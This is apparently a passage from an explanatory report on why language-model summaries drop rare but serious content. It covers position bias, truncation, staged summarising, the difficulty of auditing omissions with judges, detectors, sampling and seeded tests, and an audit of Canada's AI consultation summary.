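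Leaving out the three people is reasonable if they merely have an unusual view on tipping. Readers of an opinion summary want to know how many people hold each view, and no one's opinion has a special claim to space. When the reports describe a hazard, readers need to know whether it is real and how much harm it could do. The number of reports is evidence about that, but the 940 patients with nausea have not contradicted the three with liver failure.

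Drug regulators act on very small numbers of cases. *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes a warning sign known as Hy's Law. In a Hy's Law case, blood tests show liver cell damage and raised bilirubin, a waste product that the liver normally clears, and doctors can find no other explanation. The FDA calls one such case in a drug's trials "worrisome" and considers two highly predictive of severe liver injury once more people take the drug.

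Trials of the beta blocker dilevalol found two Hy's Law cases among about 1,000 patients. The United States did not approve the drug, and a study in Portugal, where it was on sale, found fatal liver injury. By the FDA's rule of thumb, about one patient dies or needs a transplant for every ten Hy's Law cases. Two cases in 1,000 therefore suggest that about one patient in 5,000 would die or need a transplant, or 200 if a million people took the drug. A summary of the main themes in those trials could have left out both cases and still been accurate.

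Even one report can start an investigation. Under the FDA's *Guidance for Industry* on monitoring drug safety, a single well-documented case can count as a safety signal, particularly if the reaction returned when the patient took the drug again, or if the reaction is very rare in people who do not take it.

The table shows how three rules would divide a 100-word summary of the 1,000 reports. The last column uses the arbitrary weights introduced at the start, where one liver failure counts as much as 1,000 cases of nausea or headache.

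| Side effect | Proportional | Equal | Weighted by severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nausea | 94 words | 33 words | 24 words |
| Headache | 5.7 words | 33 words | 1.4 words |
| Liver failure | 0.3 words | 33 words | 75 words |

None of these is a good plan for a safety summary. Proportional shares leave no room for liver failure. Equal shares work here only because there are three side effects; with 50, each would get two words. The safety officer does not need 75 words on liver failure when the reports give so little detail. "Three patients had liver failure, cause not established" takes eight words and could go in the first line. Severity is a good reason to include a report and put it early, but it doesn't determine how much space the report needs. The summary should also give the number of cases, so that readers do not mistake a rare event for a common one.

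Prioritising anything rare and dramatic would cause a different problem. In *LLM-TA* (2025), a language model looked for themes in interviews with parents of children with congenital heart disease. An expert complained that some of its themes overemphasised rare, dramatic experiences. One theme, about the relief of getting a diagnosis after a health crisis, drew heavily on cases of cardiac arrest, although most parents whose children had been diagnosed by chance reported more anxiety, not relief. So models do not always give more weight to what is common. The expert was right to object, because the purpose was to describe what parents typically went through.

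A summary may need to include both the typical view and a rare warning. Boehmer and colleagues tested their method on drug reviews, in which patients give their opinions of a medicine and describe what happened when they took it. A proportional summary could accurately report how satisfied patients were but omit the one review that described a dangerous reaction.

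## How position and repeated summarising remove content

Even if all 1,000 drug reports described equally common and familiar side effects, a summary could omit some of those effects because of where they appeared in the input or because an earlier round of summarising had removed them. A reader who saw only the final summary could easily mistake either cause for a preference for familiar content.

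### Neglect of the middle

A *position effect* occurs when the location of a piece of information in the input affects whether a summary keeps it. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) found that models answered questions best when the answer was near the start or end of a long input, so a graph of accuracy against position is U-shaped. GPT-3.5's accuracy could fall by more than 20 percentage points when the answer was in the middle.

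Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in summaries by six models. Summaries don't show which part of the source each sentence came from, so the researchers had to match them to the source. In one method, they took each pair of adjacent words in the summary, found every place where that pair occurred in the source, and counted the matches in each twentieth of the text. Much more of the models' wording matched the first fifth of the source than any later part. In another, they picked the source sentences that shared the most words with the summary, using only text that fitted within the model's input limit. By this measure, summaries drew heavily on the first and last tenths, with a clear U shape for medical papers and television scripts.

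The researchers also gave models one relevant document among several irrelevant ones, labelled each as relevant or irrelevant, and asked for a summary of the relevant one. The summaries were noticeably worse when that document was in the middle. This is better evidence than the matching, because the researchers tested the same document in different positions.

In another test, the researchers replaced all the middle documents with random ones. Scores fell only moderately, which they took as a sign that models largely ignore the middle. But scores fell by less than 9% when they removed those documents, so the middle may have held little that counted toward the score.

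*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) shows mathematically that the design of these models can give the first and last tokens the most influence, a U-shaped bias, even without any influence from the training data. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the first tokens can influence all the others, while other connections help the latest tokens keep their influence.

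### Why the matching method changes the answer

Matching by word pairs works poorly when a model rewords its source. Suppose a report says "hepatic failure developed in a 61-year-old woman" and the summary says "one patient's liver stopped working". The two share no word pair, so the method finds no source for the summary sentence. A common phrase such as "patients reported" may also match hundreds of places the model did not use.

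Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues (2025), in *Not Lost After All*, argue that this problem created much of the supposed neglect of the middle. They matched sentences with a cross-encoder, a small model that reads a summary sentence and a source sentence together and scores how close they are in meaning. They then compared its matches with those of professional annotators on two collections of news summaries. On the more heavily reworded collection, 78% of its matches were correct, compared with 50% for word pairs. Matching by word pairs had traced too little summary content to the beginnings of articles and too much to the endings.

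With the better method, the U shape disappeared from summaries of news articles and short chats. In one news collection, the content that five models used had an average position between 0.36 and 0.42, where 0 is the start of the text and 1 is the end. The average for human summaries was 0.32, so people relied on the opening more than the models did.

Document order still affected the summaries. Rahimi and colleagues joined two documents and had the models summarise them in both orders. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the number of sentences a model drew on from a document changed significantly depending on whether it came first or second. GPT-3.5, for example, used an average of 4.03 sentences from a news article when it came first and 4.77 when it came second. Order had less effect on which parts of each document the models drew on, and these mostly stayed the same.

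For sets of several news articles, one of the paper's arguments that models use the middle is weak. It relies on an average position near 0.5, but a summary that took half its content from the first tenth and half from the last would have the same average. The comparison with human summaries is more convincing, since most of the models drew on the articles in nearly the same pattern as people. Scientific papers were an exception, with Mistral 7B taking 38% of its content from the first section, compared with 27% for human writers.

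Position effects sometimes remain even when sentences are matched by meaning. Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues (2025), in *PoSum-Bench*, used this kind of matching on 2,773 English and French conversations and still found them, more strongly in shorter conversations. They looked for source sentences with no close counterpart in the summary, which makes more sense for finding omissions than starting from the summary and looking for its sources, as Rahimi and colleagues did.

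### Which article comes first

Shuffling whole articles avoids some of these difficulties because it changes their position but not their content. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, assembled 40 sets of three news articles on abortion. Each set had one article supporting abortion rights, one neutral and one opposed. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each set in all six possible orders.

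The summaries were closer to whichever article came first, according to BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context. Scores for the second and third articles did not differ. Position explained 4% to 7% of the variation in scores, a small to medium effect. Position had no significant effect on ROUGE, which compares wording, or on a measure of factual consistency. Ma suggests that the model adopted the first article's framing and vocabulary, which could slant a summary without leaving out any facts from the other two articles.

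Huang and colleagues also varied which article came first in their political comparison. They ran 195 statistical tests on 13 open models and found no significant effect on fairness. The two results are compatible because Huang and colleagues measured the summary's political balance, not its closeness to the first article. Both studies used short inputs, so they reveal little about how a model would treat a report in the middle of 1,000.

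Position affects newer models less, at least when they are answering questions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the answer in one of 20 documents and varied that document's position. GPT-5.2's accuracy in English varied by 2.1 percentage points between its best and worst positions, compared with 6.8 for a small Qwen model. Accuracy varied even less for models that reasoned at length before answering, though most models were still slightly more accurate when the answer was near the start or end.

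### Speakers in the European Parliament

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on longer inputs. Five models wrote 2,000 summaries of 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, which contained 1,242 speeches in total. Another model then reconstructed what each speaker had said from each summary, and BERTScore was used to compare the reconstructions with the original speeches. Three experts judged 96% of a sample of reconstructions accurate, so a low score usually meant that the summary itself had left the speaker out or misrepresented them.

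The table gives typical scores from 0 to 1, calculated from the study's published regression. The first three score columns are for summaries written in one step. The last is for a staged method in which the model summarised each speech under fixed headings, such as position and proposal, combined the material under each heading, and then wrote the final summary.

| Model | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker | Middle speaker, staged |
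|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The Claude models favoured early speakers, while the two small models favoured late ones and left out many in the middle. GPT-5 covered speakers most evenly. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not reduce the effect of speaking order, and it lowered GPT-5's scores.

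The staged method raised middle speakers' scores with every model, though only slightly for some. A simpler version, which didn't combine material by heading, made the small models' scores more uneven across speakers. Phi-4's score for the last speaker rose from 0.19 to about 0.55, while the middle speaker's stayed at 0.08.

Cunningham and colleagues did not shuffle the speeches, so some of the extra attention to opening and closing speeches could be deserved. Those speakers may present the proposal or reply to everyone else. But that would not explain why different models favoured opposite ends of the same debates.

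Language had a smaller effect than speaking order. Speakers of languages with fewer Wikipedia articles, a rough stand-in for how often a language appears in training data, tended to score lower. Their scores were still lower when the models received official English translations, so the models' lack of practice with the original language cannot explain the gap. The translations may have lost some of the content, or BERTScore may work less well for the original languages.

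The Claude models also represented left-of-centre parties more fully, even after the researchers allowed for speaking order. The difference was mainly in how much of each speech the summaries included, and there was little sign that they distorted what they kept. Frequency in the batch is unlikely to explain the difference, since the largest group in the parliament was the centre-right European People's Party. Phi-4 showed a similar lean, but only with the staged method, because its one-step summaries left out too many speakers for any party difference to show.

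### Reports the model never reads

A model can summarise only the text it receives. Every model has a limit on the length of its input, and some software handles longer inputs by *truncation*, cutting off whatever exceeds the limit. The GPT-3.5 model that Ravaut and colleagues tested could take about 16,000 tokens. If each drug report had 100 words, roughly the first 120 reports would fit. If the reports were in random order, the chance that these included at least one of the three liver failures would be about 32%.

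The leading models of 2026 could take all 1,000 reports at once. Small models may still have tight limits, such as the 1,024-token limit of the Bengali summariser in *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026).

Other systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search the collection first and give the model only the results. In a typical design, described in *Automated Summarization of Financial News Using Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), software splits the documents into chunks and gives the model the ones closest in meaning to the user's query.

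Whether the software finds the rare reports depends heavily on the query. A search for "liver failure" should find all three. A search for "side effects patients reported" matches all 1,000 reports about equally well. If the software passes on 50 and its choice among them is more or less arbitrary, the chance of including at least one liver failure is 14%. The safety officer would therefore have to suspect liver failure already to find it reliably. Morrissey (2026) adds in *ReadingMachine* that such a system has no access to what the search excluded, so readers of the summary get no warning about it.

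### Summaries of summaries

*Staged summarising* means summarising parts of a large input separately, then summarising those summaries. Programmers often call it map-reduce. It lets a model cover any amount of text, but each stage can drop more content. If a patient's symptoms are at the end of one part and the diagnosis is at the start of the next, the model never processes the two original passages together.

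Suppose the software sorts the 1,000 drug reports at random into 20 batches of 50. Wherever the first liver-failure report lands, 950 of the remaining 999 places are in other batches. If the second report lands in one of those, 900 of the remaining 998 places are in batches with neither report. The chance that all three reports land in different batches is therefore

(950/999) × (900/998) ≈ 0.86

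If 1,000 reports that include three liver failures are split at random into 20 batches of 50, there is an 86% chance that no batch contains more than one liver failure. Each case then looks like a single oddity among 50 reports, and the model can't detect that there are three. Nausea appears in every batch, and headache in about 19 of the 20.

Suppose, using invented rates, that a batch summary includes a lone liver-failure report half the time, and that the merging step keeps half of the reports that reach it. Each report then survives both stages with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the three reports survive or disappear independently, the chance that at least one reaches the final summary is 1 − 0.75³ ≈ 0.58. The table shows how much this result depends on the assumed rate.

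| Chance of keeping a report at each stage | Each report survives | At least one survives | All three survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.12 | less than 0.001 |

Even at 0.9, the final summary understates the number of cases almost half the time. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because if the instructions ask for main themes, every batch summary may drop its liver failure report for the same reason. If the three reports always survived or disappeared together, the middle row's 0.58 would fall to 0.25. But the merging step might give liver failure more weight because three batch summaries mention it, which would raise the figure.

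Removing duplicates can also hide how many cases there were. The Bengali summariser overlaps its chunks by three sentences, so neighbouring summaries may repeat each other. It divides the number of words two sentences share by the number of distinct words across both, and drops one sentence if the result exceeds 0.75. "One patient had liver failure" and "One patient had severe liver failure" score 5/6, or 0.83, so it would drop one. The two sentences probably describe the same patient if they come from a single document, but in separate batches of drug reports they would describe two people.

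Real retention rates probably vary a great deal between kinds of content. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), models passed on a text through 100 rounds. On average, 8.8 of its 26 pieces of information survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 rounds. The main points of the story persisted, while evidence and expressions of uncertainty soon disappeared. If every piece had been equally likely to survive each round, about 21 would have been left after 20 rounds. "Cause not established" might therefore vanish before "liver failure". Staged summarising usually has only a few rounds, so its losses should be smaller.

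Ravaut and colleagues tested whether summarising in stages would stop models from neglecting the middle of their input, and found mixed results. It helped with scientific papers, perhaps because these have clear sections, but seemed to harm summaries of other texts. Asking GPT-3.5 to pay attention to the middle worked better. Morrissey argues that staged summaries often drop claims that few documents make, but did not measure this.

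Reading a document in parts can also preserve details. *AstroMLab 5* (2025), a collection of summaries of about 408,000 astrophysics papers, switched to chunks of about 10,000 characters because models often left out important details when they summarised a whole paper at once. In the legal study by Dou and colleagues, the piece-by-piece search that recovered missing settlement details also helped with the other items, and overall it found 28 percentage points more of the listed information than one-step summaries contained.

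### Finding the cause of an omission

Anyone who can rerun the summariser can test for these causes. The first step is to run it several times with nothing changed, because chance alone may decide whether an item appears. If liver failure appears in half of the summaries, one run reveals very little, but the chance that ten runs all omit it is about one in 1,000.

The next step is to shuffle the reports and run the summariser several times on each order. If liver failure appears in the summary more often when its reports are near the beginning or end, position is at least part of the cause. Changing the batch size tests whether summarising in stages loses content. With four batches of 250, the chance that the three liver failures are all in different batches falls from 86% to 38%. This test is harder to interpret than shuffling, because larger batches also make the inputs longer and each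 report a smaller share of its batch.

If a model compares the resulting summaries, their order needs shuffling as well. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models judged pairs of summaries in both orders. For 24% to 53% of the pairs, depending on the model, the judge chose the same position both times, even though the summaries had swapped places.

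If a case is still left out after all these changes, the model may be unfamiliar with the condition, but the case may also be left out because it is rare in the batch or because the instructions ask for main themes. To test the effect of familiarity, the auditor would still have to swap in an equally serious but less well-known condition and compare the results.

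## Why omissions are hard to audit

To find false statements in a summary, a checker can compare each statement with the source. The nausea-and-headache summary would pass that check, and nothing in it indicates that liver failure was left out. To find the omission, the checker has to read the 1,000 reports, decide what the safety officer needed to know, and check whether the summary includes it. This takes longer when the source is larger.

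Researchers have mostly studied hallucination, which is easier to audit than omission. In early 2026, Reiter searched the papers from two large 2025 conferences on language technology, ACL and EMNLP. At ACL, 96 papers mentioned "hallucination" and none mentioned "omission". At EMNLP, the counts were 64 and 1. Among papers published up to early 2024, the ratio of hallucination to omission mentions had been about five to one. These quick keyword searches would miss papers that discuss omissions under names such as "coverage" or "completeness". Even so, the gap is hard to justify given the harm omissions can cause. Reiter cites a study of models' recommendations for 100 real medical cases, in which 23% of cases drew a response that could cause serious harm, and 76% of those responses were harmful because of an omission.

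### Asking the model, or looking inside it

The easiest audit is to ask the model why it left something out. But the model generates its answer as new text, the same way it generated the summary, and that answer may not describe how it chose what to include. In the salience experiments, models' ratings of what matters were a poor guide to what their summaries kept. The safety officer also can't ask why liver failure is missing without already knowing about it.

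With an open model, researchers can examine the activations instead. This is how they found the attention heads that tracked which words a summary would keep, but that evidence was only correlational. Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, studied activations in two models trained to grade summaries. They planted errors such as a wrong name or number, then restored the activations from the correct summary one place at a time to see which places changed the grade. The signal of an error appeared at the altered word and moved to the end of the input in the middle layers, and the grade was set in layers 25 to 26 of 32. None of the eight types of error was an omission, because the method needs an altered word at a known position.

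### Comparing the summary with a reference

Researchers often score a summary by its overlap with one that a person wrote. The simplest version of ROUGE counts shared words:

score = 2 × shared words / (words in the summary + words in the reference)

Suppose the reference is "Patients mostly reported nausea, with some reports of headache and three of liver failure", which has 14 words.

| Summary | Words | Shared | Score |
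|---|---|---|---|
| Patients mostly reported nausea, with some reports of headache. | 9 | 9 | 0.78 |
| Nausea was the commonest complaint, a few people had headaches, and three patients developed hepatic failure. | 16 | 5 | 0.33 |

The summary that omits liver failure scores more than twice as high as the one that includes it. Scores that compare meanings would handle "hepatic" better, but in a longer summary one missing finding would still have little effect on the total.

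The reference can also be incomplete. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections of medical consultations against the consultation transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the averages in the two collections were 10.7 and 7.1 per note. Missing facts were the most common kind. The standard was strict, since a concise note can reasonably leave out much of a conversation. But if the clinician left out an important fact, a model that includes it does not get a higher overlap score.

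### A second model as judge

Many organisations have a second model review the first one's work. To test this kind of review, Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of medical notes. One note in each pair contained every fact on a list drawn from the transcript, and the other was the same note with a single error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202.

The researchers tried eight simple designs for the judge, which varied in whether the prompt asked about completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. The main measure was the share of pairs in which the judge rated the flawed note below the complete one, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 0.5. The designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The researchers' own production judge scored 0.89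 on added or altered content and 0.52 on omissions. A Gemini model did somewhat better, but its best result on omissions was 0.68, against 0.96 on added or altered content.

In practice, a judge has only one note and no complete version to compare it with. The design that did best when comparing pairs flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some designs caught over 40% of the omissions, but they also flagged about a third of the complete notes.

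Two other studies also suggest that models have trouble detecting omissions. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable answers to vocabulary questions. They caught 71% to 86% of the wrong answers that researchers had added. The two smaller models restored only 10% to 15% of the right answers that researchers had deleted. The largest restored 37.5%, but it also proposed more than five unsupported additions for every list that had nothing wrong with it. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested how well models agreed with clinicians about whether medical chatbot answers were complete. On one of its two datasets, the best combination of model and instructions scored 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

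People miss omissions too, though perhaps not more often than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of both the omissions and the factual errors planted in them.

An audit's results can depend more on the reviewer's instructions than on the notes. In *One note in three*, a companion audit of three commercial note-writing products, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave a reviewing model the same list of possible errors of all kinds under two sets of instructions. The model upheld 9.3% of the errors under the strict set, which told it to reject any error it could defensibly reject, and 79.0% under the lenient set. The share of sampled notes judged to contain an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard and the reviewing model. A published omission rate therefore means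 little without the reviewer's instructions.

### Noticing a gap

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible reason why judges do so badly. It tested 14 models by giving them an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, then asking for the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences, and proposed code changes. The F1 score combines the share of missing lines that the model found with the share of its listed lines that were really missing.

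The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2 out of 100. The three models tested on both removed and inserted lines scored 30 to 74 at identifying lines removed from poems, but all scored about 99.5 at identifying Harry Potter lines inserted into the poems.

Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss deleted lines because of the attention mechanism, since a deleted line leaves no tokens in the edited copy to attend to. To test this, they put a marker wherever a line was missing, and scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits their explanation, but a marker also shows the model where to look, so it would help under almost any explanation. An auditor couldn't add these markers without already knowing where the omissions are.

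Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suspect that a long gap is easier than scattered ones because the model can recite the original without interruption.

Newer scores are much higher on part of the test. The website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still lists 2025 models at the top, but *Croissant Tasks* (2026) reports a rerun with Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on numbers. It scored only 23 or 45 on code, depending on the prompt. It found at least 93% of the missing lines of code, but its scores were low because it also listed many lines that were not missing.

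The way the researchers ran the test also mattered. In their first attempt, the two prompts scored 59 and 71 across all three kinds of document. They then split the job into batches of 80 examples, checked for missing answers and reran the faulty batches, which raised the scores to 92 and 96. So the 2025 results no longer show that language models can't notice missing text. Claude 4 Sonnet is also well behind the leading models of late 2026. The weakness may last longer with images. In *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), nine recent models noticed a missing essential part of an object in only about half of the edited pictures.

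Someone auditing a summary has to pick out the few omissions that matter. AbsenceBench tests whether a model can find missing lines, which an ordinary program can do by comparing two files, so even a perfect score would not make a model a good auditor of summaries.

### Listing the facts first

An audit can check for specific facts instead of asking whether anything is missing. Fox and colleagues had a model list the important facts in the transcript without access to the note. A second step removed weak or repeated facts and graded the rest for severity, and a third checked whether each remaining fact was in the note. The researchers also tested a single prompt that covered all these steps. An automatic prompt optimiser had written it, arriving at the same procedure without the researchers designing it. This prompt worked well only when the model could reason at length before answering,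 which the simple judges could not do.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Simple judge, best on pairs | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Production judge, told to report omissions | 25.6% | 12.1% |
| Separate steps: list, then check | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt: list, then check | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Listing first clearly helps, but the best method still misses most of the incomplete notes. The companion audit found a verified omission in 15.4% of notes, or 154 in every 1,000. At its detection and false-alarm rates, the single prompt would flag 57 of those 154 notes and miss 97. It would also flag about 52 of the other 846.

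Those rates may not carry over to real notes. The researchers chose the flagging rules for both listing methods after running the tests, and none of the thresholds worked unchanged on notes from commercial products. Both methods also failed when a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note, for example, when an examination finding appeared only in the doctor's conclusions.

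The method cannot flag a fact that the lister leaves out. In a check on 27 consultations the researchers had written themselves, the lister recovered 646 of 650 known facts. But consultations are short, and the facts in these were mostly the kind a medical note is supposed to contain. A lister working through 1,000 reports in one go could leave out liver failure for any of the reasons a summariser might.

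### Omission detectors

*Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues, 2025) presents a French dataset validated by medical experts and a detector called EmbedKDECheck. The detector uses a small language model to turn the words of the source and the summary into numbers, then applies anomaly detection to find omissions. It needs only the two texts and little computing power, so a hospital could run it on a summary from any model. The paper describes its performance as satisfactory.

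In a later test, however, EmbedKDECheck performed at about chance. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, built an English version and tried it on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, where it scored 0.501 (chance is 0.5). This does not refute the original result, because the test used a different language, subject and code. The omissions were also small. For example, in one pair, "nearly three quarters" of schools had become "a large share".

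Their own detector tests one fact at a time by changing the source. An open model computes how probable the summary is given the original source, then given a source in which only that fact is different:

effect = average log P(summary word | original source) − average log P(summary word | changed source)

Suppose an auditor changes "liver failure" to "kidney failure" in the three reports. A summary that mentions liver failure should become much less probable, because the changed source no longer supports it. The probability of the nausea-and-headache summary should hardly change, so a small change suggests an omission.

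With several replacements for each fact, the detector scored 0.76 to 0.83, depending on the model. The score is the chance that the detector ranks a random summary with the omission as more suspicious than a random summary without it. The best method that only compared the texts scored 0.64. But much of the signal came from wording. When Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the effect of rephrasing a fact without changing its meaning, the scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.62. In one case, replacing "simple" with "straightforward" reversed the result.

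They also restored one model's original activations at the changed words, which made the most difference in the earliest layer. Both this test and the detector require knowing which fact to look for. An auditor who already suspects liver failure can search the summary for it. The detector would be more useful for facts that a summary could express in many ways, as long as someone else supplied the list of facts to check.

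### Reading a sample of the sources

An auditor who doesn't trust another model could read some of the reports. Suppose the safety officer picks 100 of the 1,000 at random. The chance that all three liver-failure reports are among the 900 unread ones is

(900/1,000) × (899/999) × (898/998) ≈ 0.73

The officer therefore has only about a 27% chance of finding at least one of them. The other 73% of the time, the sample contains only nausea and headache, and the summary looks complete. The officer would need to check 631 reports for a 95% chance of finding at least one case, or 950 if the batch contained only one.

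Sampling is much better for checking common findings than rare ones. A sample of a hundred reports would show that nausea dominates, and would probably include several headaches. If the sample matches the summary, that is good evidence that the summary describes the typical report correctly, but very weak evidence about anything that occurs three times in 1,000 reports.

### Planting rare items

A *seeded test* gets round this by planting a known rare item in the input and checking whether the summary keeps it. The auditor knows what should appear, so nobody has to read the other reports. The difficulty is the number of tests. If a summariser misses 1% of planted items, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a miss is 0.99ⁿ. To rule out a miss rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, the auditor needs this chance to be below 5%:

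n > log 0.05 / log 0.99 ≈ 298

So it takes 299 tests without a miss. One miss raises the requirement to 473. The table shows what other numbers of tests would establish if the summariser passed them all.

| Tests without a miss | Highest miss rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Software can easily run 300 tests, but the tests have to differ, because running one batch 300 times mostly shows how the model treats that batch. A better set would vary the condition, its wording, its position and the surrounding reports. The result would still apply only to items like those the auditor planted, and to the model and instructions tested.

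Real items may be harder for a model to keep in a summary than planted ones. A tester is likely to write "liver failure", while a real report might describe yellow eyes and confusion. Planted text may also differ in style from its surroundings, which can make it much easier to find, as with the Harry Potter lines. Testers can plant only dangers that someone has thought of, so a model may pass by keeping a well-known condition but still omit an unfamiliar one.

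The companion audit gives some indirect evidence that invented consultations are easier for the software than real ones, even when their writers try to make them hard. Verified errors of any kind appeared in 43% and 28% of the notes from two collections of recorded consultations. They appeared in 18% of the notes from consultations that the researchers had written with deliberate traps for the software, and in 14% of the notes from consultations written without knowledge of the traps. But these consultations were entirely invented and may have been shorter or tidier than real ones, so the figures do not measure the effect of planting one item in a real document.

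Planting items in a source to see whether a summariser includes them can also make a test too hard. Fox and colleagues found that about a third of the facts in their complete medical notes appeared in more than one place. If a real source repeats its important findings in the same way, a summariser has several chances to pick up each one and is more likely to miss a planted item that appears only once.

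### Canada's consultation on AI

In October 2025, the Canadian government spent 30 days asking the public about its AI strategy. The consultation had 26 questions and drew 64,600 responses from 11,383 people. The government used Cohere Command A, GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash to "read through the submissions and identify common themes", and said that this reduced many months of work to weeks (quoted in Geist, *An Illusion of Consensus*). *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) reports that the government also described human review at several stages and a target of at least 90% accuracy in sorting the responses into categories. Officials then used the output in drafting the published report.

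A 90% accuracy target for sorting responses does not limit what the report can leave out. The software could put every sceptical response in the right category, and the report could still omit that category. If a rare category held 5% of responses, the software could also misplace all of them and still meet the target.

Mahajan's audit, published in April 2026, covered two of the eight policy areas: education and skills, and safety and public trust. After removing very short, French, duplicate and off-topic responses, it had 2,496 people's answers on education and 2,757 on trust. The official summary of each area had six sentences. Software turned each person's combined answers, and each summary sentence, into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. A person's coverage was

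coverage = highest similarity between the person's answers and any of the six sentences

For comparison, Mahajan drew six people at random, treated their answers as the summary, and repeated this 2,000 times.

| | Education | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage, official summary | 0.514 | 0.533 |
| Average coverage, six random people | 0.565 | 0.579 |
| People counted as excluded | 16.9% | 15.3% |
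| Highest exclusion rate in any group | 78.6% | 88.1% |

The official summaries scored 9.1% and 8.0% below the random answers. Mahajan concludes that they represented the public worse than a random handful of responses would have. Style may explain part of this gap, since people's answers tend to resemble one another more than they resemble a government report. Mahajan acknowledges that the measure doesn't distinguish between leaving a point out and fairly generalising it. For example, a response saying that AI would destroy the teaching profession would be only moderately similar to a summary that mentioned concerns about job displacement, even though the summary included the point.

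We can learn very little from the overall exclusion rates. Mahajan counted people as excluded if their coverage was more than one standard deviation below the average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of people fall below that threshold however good the summary is, because a better summary would raise both the average and the threshold.

Coverage varied widely between groups. Software sorted the answers into nine groups for education and seven for trust. Among the 173 people who criticised the way schools adopt technology, 78.6% fell below the coverage threshold, as did 88.1% of the 193 people who distrusted technology and its oversight. No one in the group that wrote about workforce skills fell below it. The same groups were worst covered when measured with two other embedding models, although the rankings of individuals often differed.

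Some of the groups do not fit Mahajan's description of this as the exclusion of dissent. Only 0.7% of the group labelled as sceptical about AI in education fell below the line, while half of a group that favoured transparency and regulation did. The official summary on trust also included a sentence about strong scepticism and strict regulation. The audit gives good reason to reread the answers of the two worst-covered groups, but weaker support for a general claim that dissent is excluded.

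Another of its findings proves less than Mahajan suggests. About 80% of the key phrases in the summaries also appeared in people's answers, but only 13% to 18% of the phrases in the answers appeared in the summaries. Mahajan calls this pattern inconsistent with good-faith compression. But the software took 30 phrases from each summary and more than 2,200 from the answers, so almost any accurate summary of that length would produce a similar imbalance.

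The audit also can't show that a language model caused the gaps. Officials may have written or edited the final sentences, and Mahajan did not use the government's internal categories, which might have shown where a view disappeared.

Outsiders could attempt these audits only because the sources were public. When Geist wrote in February 2026, the government had published its summary of the public responses but not the responses themselves, so readers could not tell what the summary left out. But it had published all 32 reports from its expert advisers. Geist had ChatGPT and Perplexity summarise those reports, asking for disagreements as well as themes, and compared the results with the official version. The experts disagreed about how quickly and how broadly to regulate AI, while the government's summary presented trust as a settled goal. The models may have left things out too, and asking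 for disagreements naturally turns up more disagreements, but anyone who doubts the comparison can check it against the 32 reports. By April, Mahajan could also download the public's answers, under the government's open licence.

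## What omissions do to decisions

Geist and Mahajan checked a summary against its sources, but many readers cannot do this or do not have time, so they decide from the summary alone.

Suppose the drug-safety officer has to decide by Friday whether the new medicine needs an urgent review, and has only the nausea-and-headache summary. If the summary had wrongly included kidney failure, the officer would look for those reports, find none and lose an hour. It left out liver failures instead, so the officer doesn't know to look for them. The model might well answer correctly if asked whether any patients had liver problems, but the summary gives the officer no more reason to ask about the liver than about the eyes or the lungs. Unlike a paper form with a blank box, a fluent summary doesn't show that something is missing.

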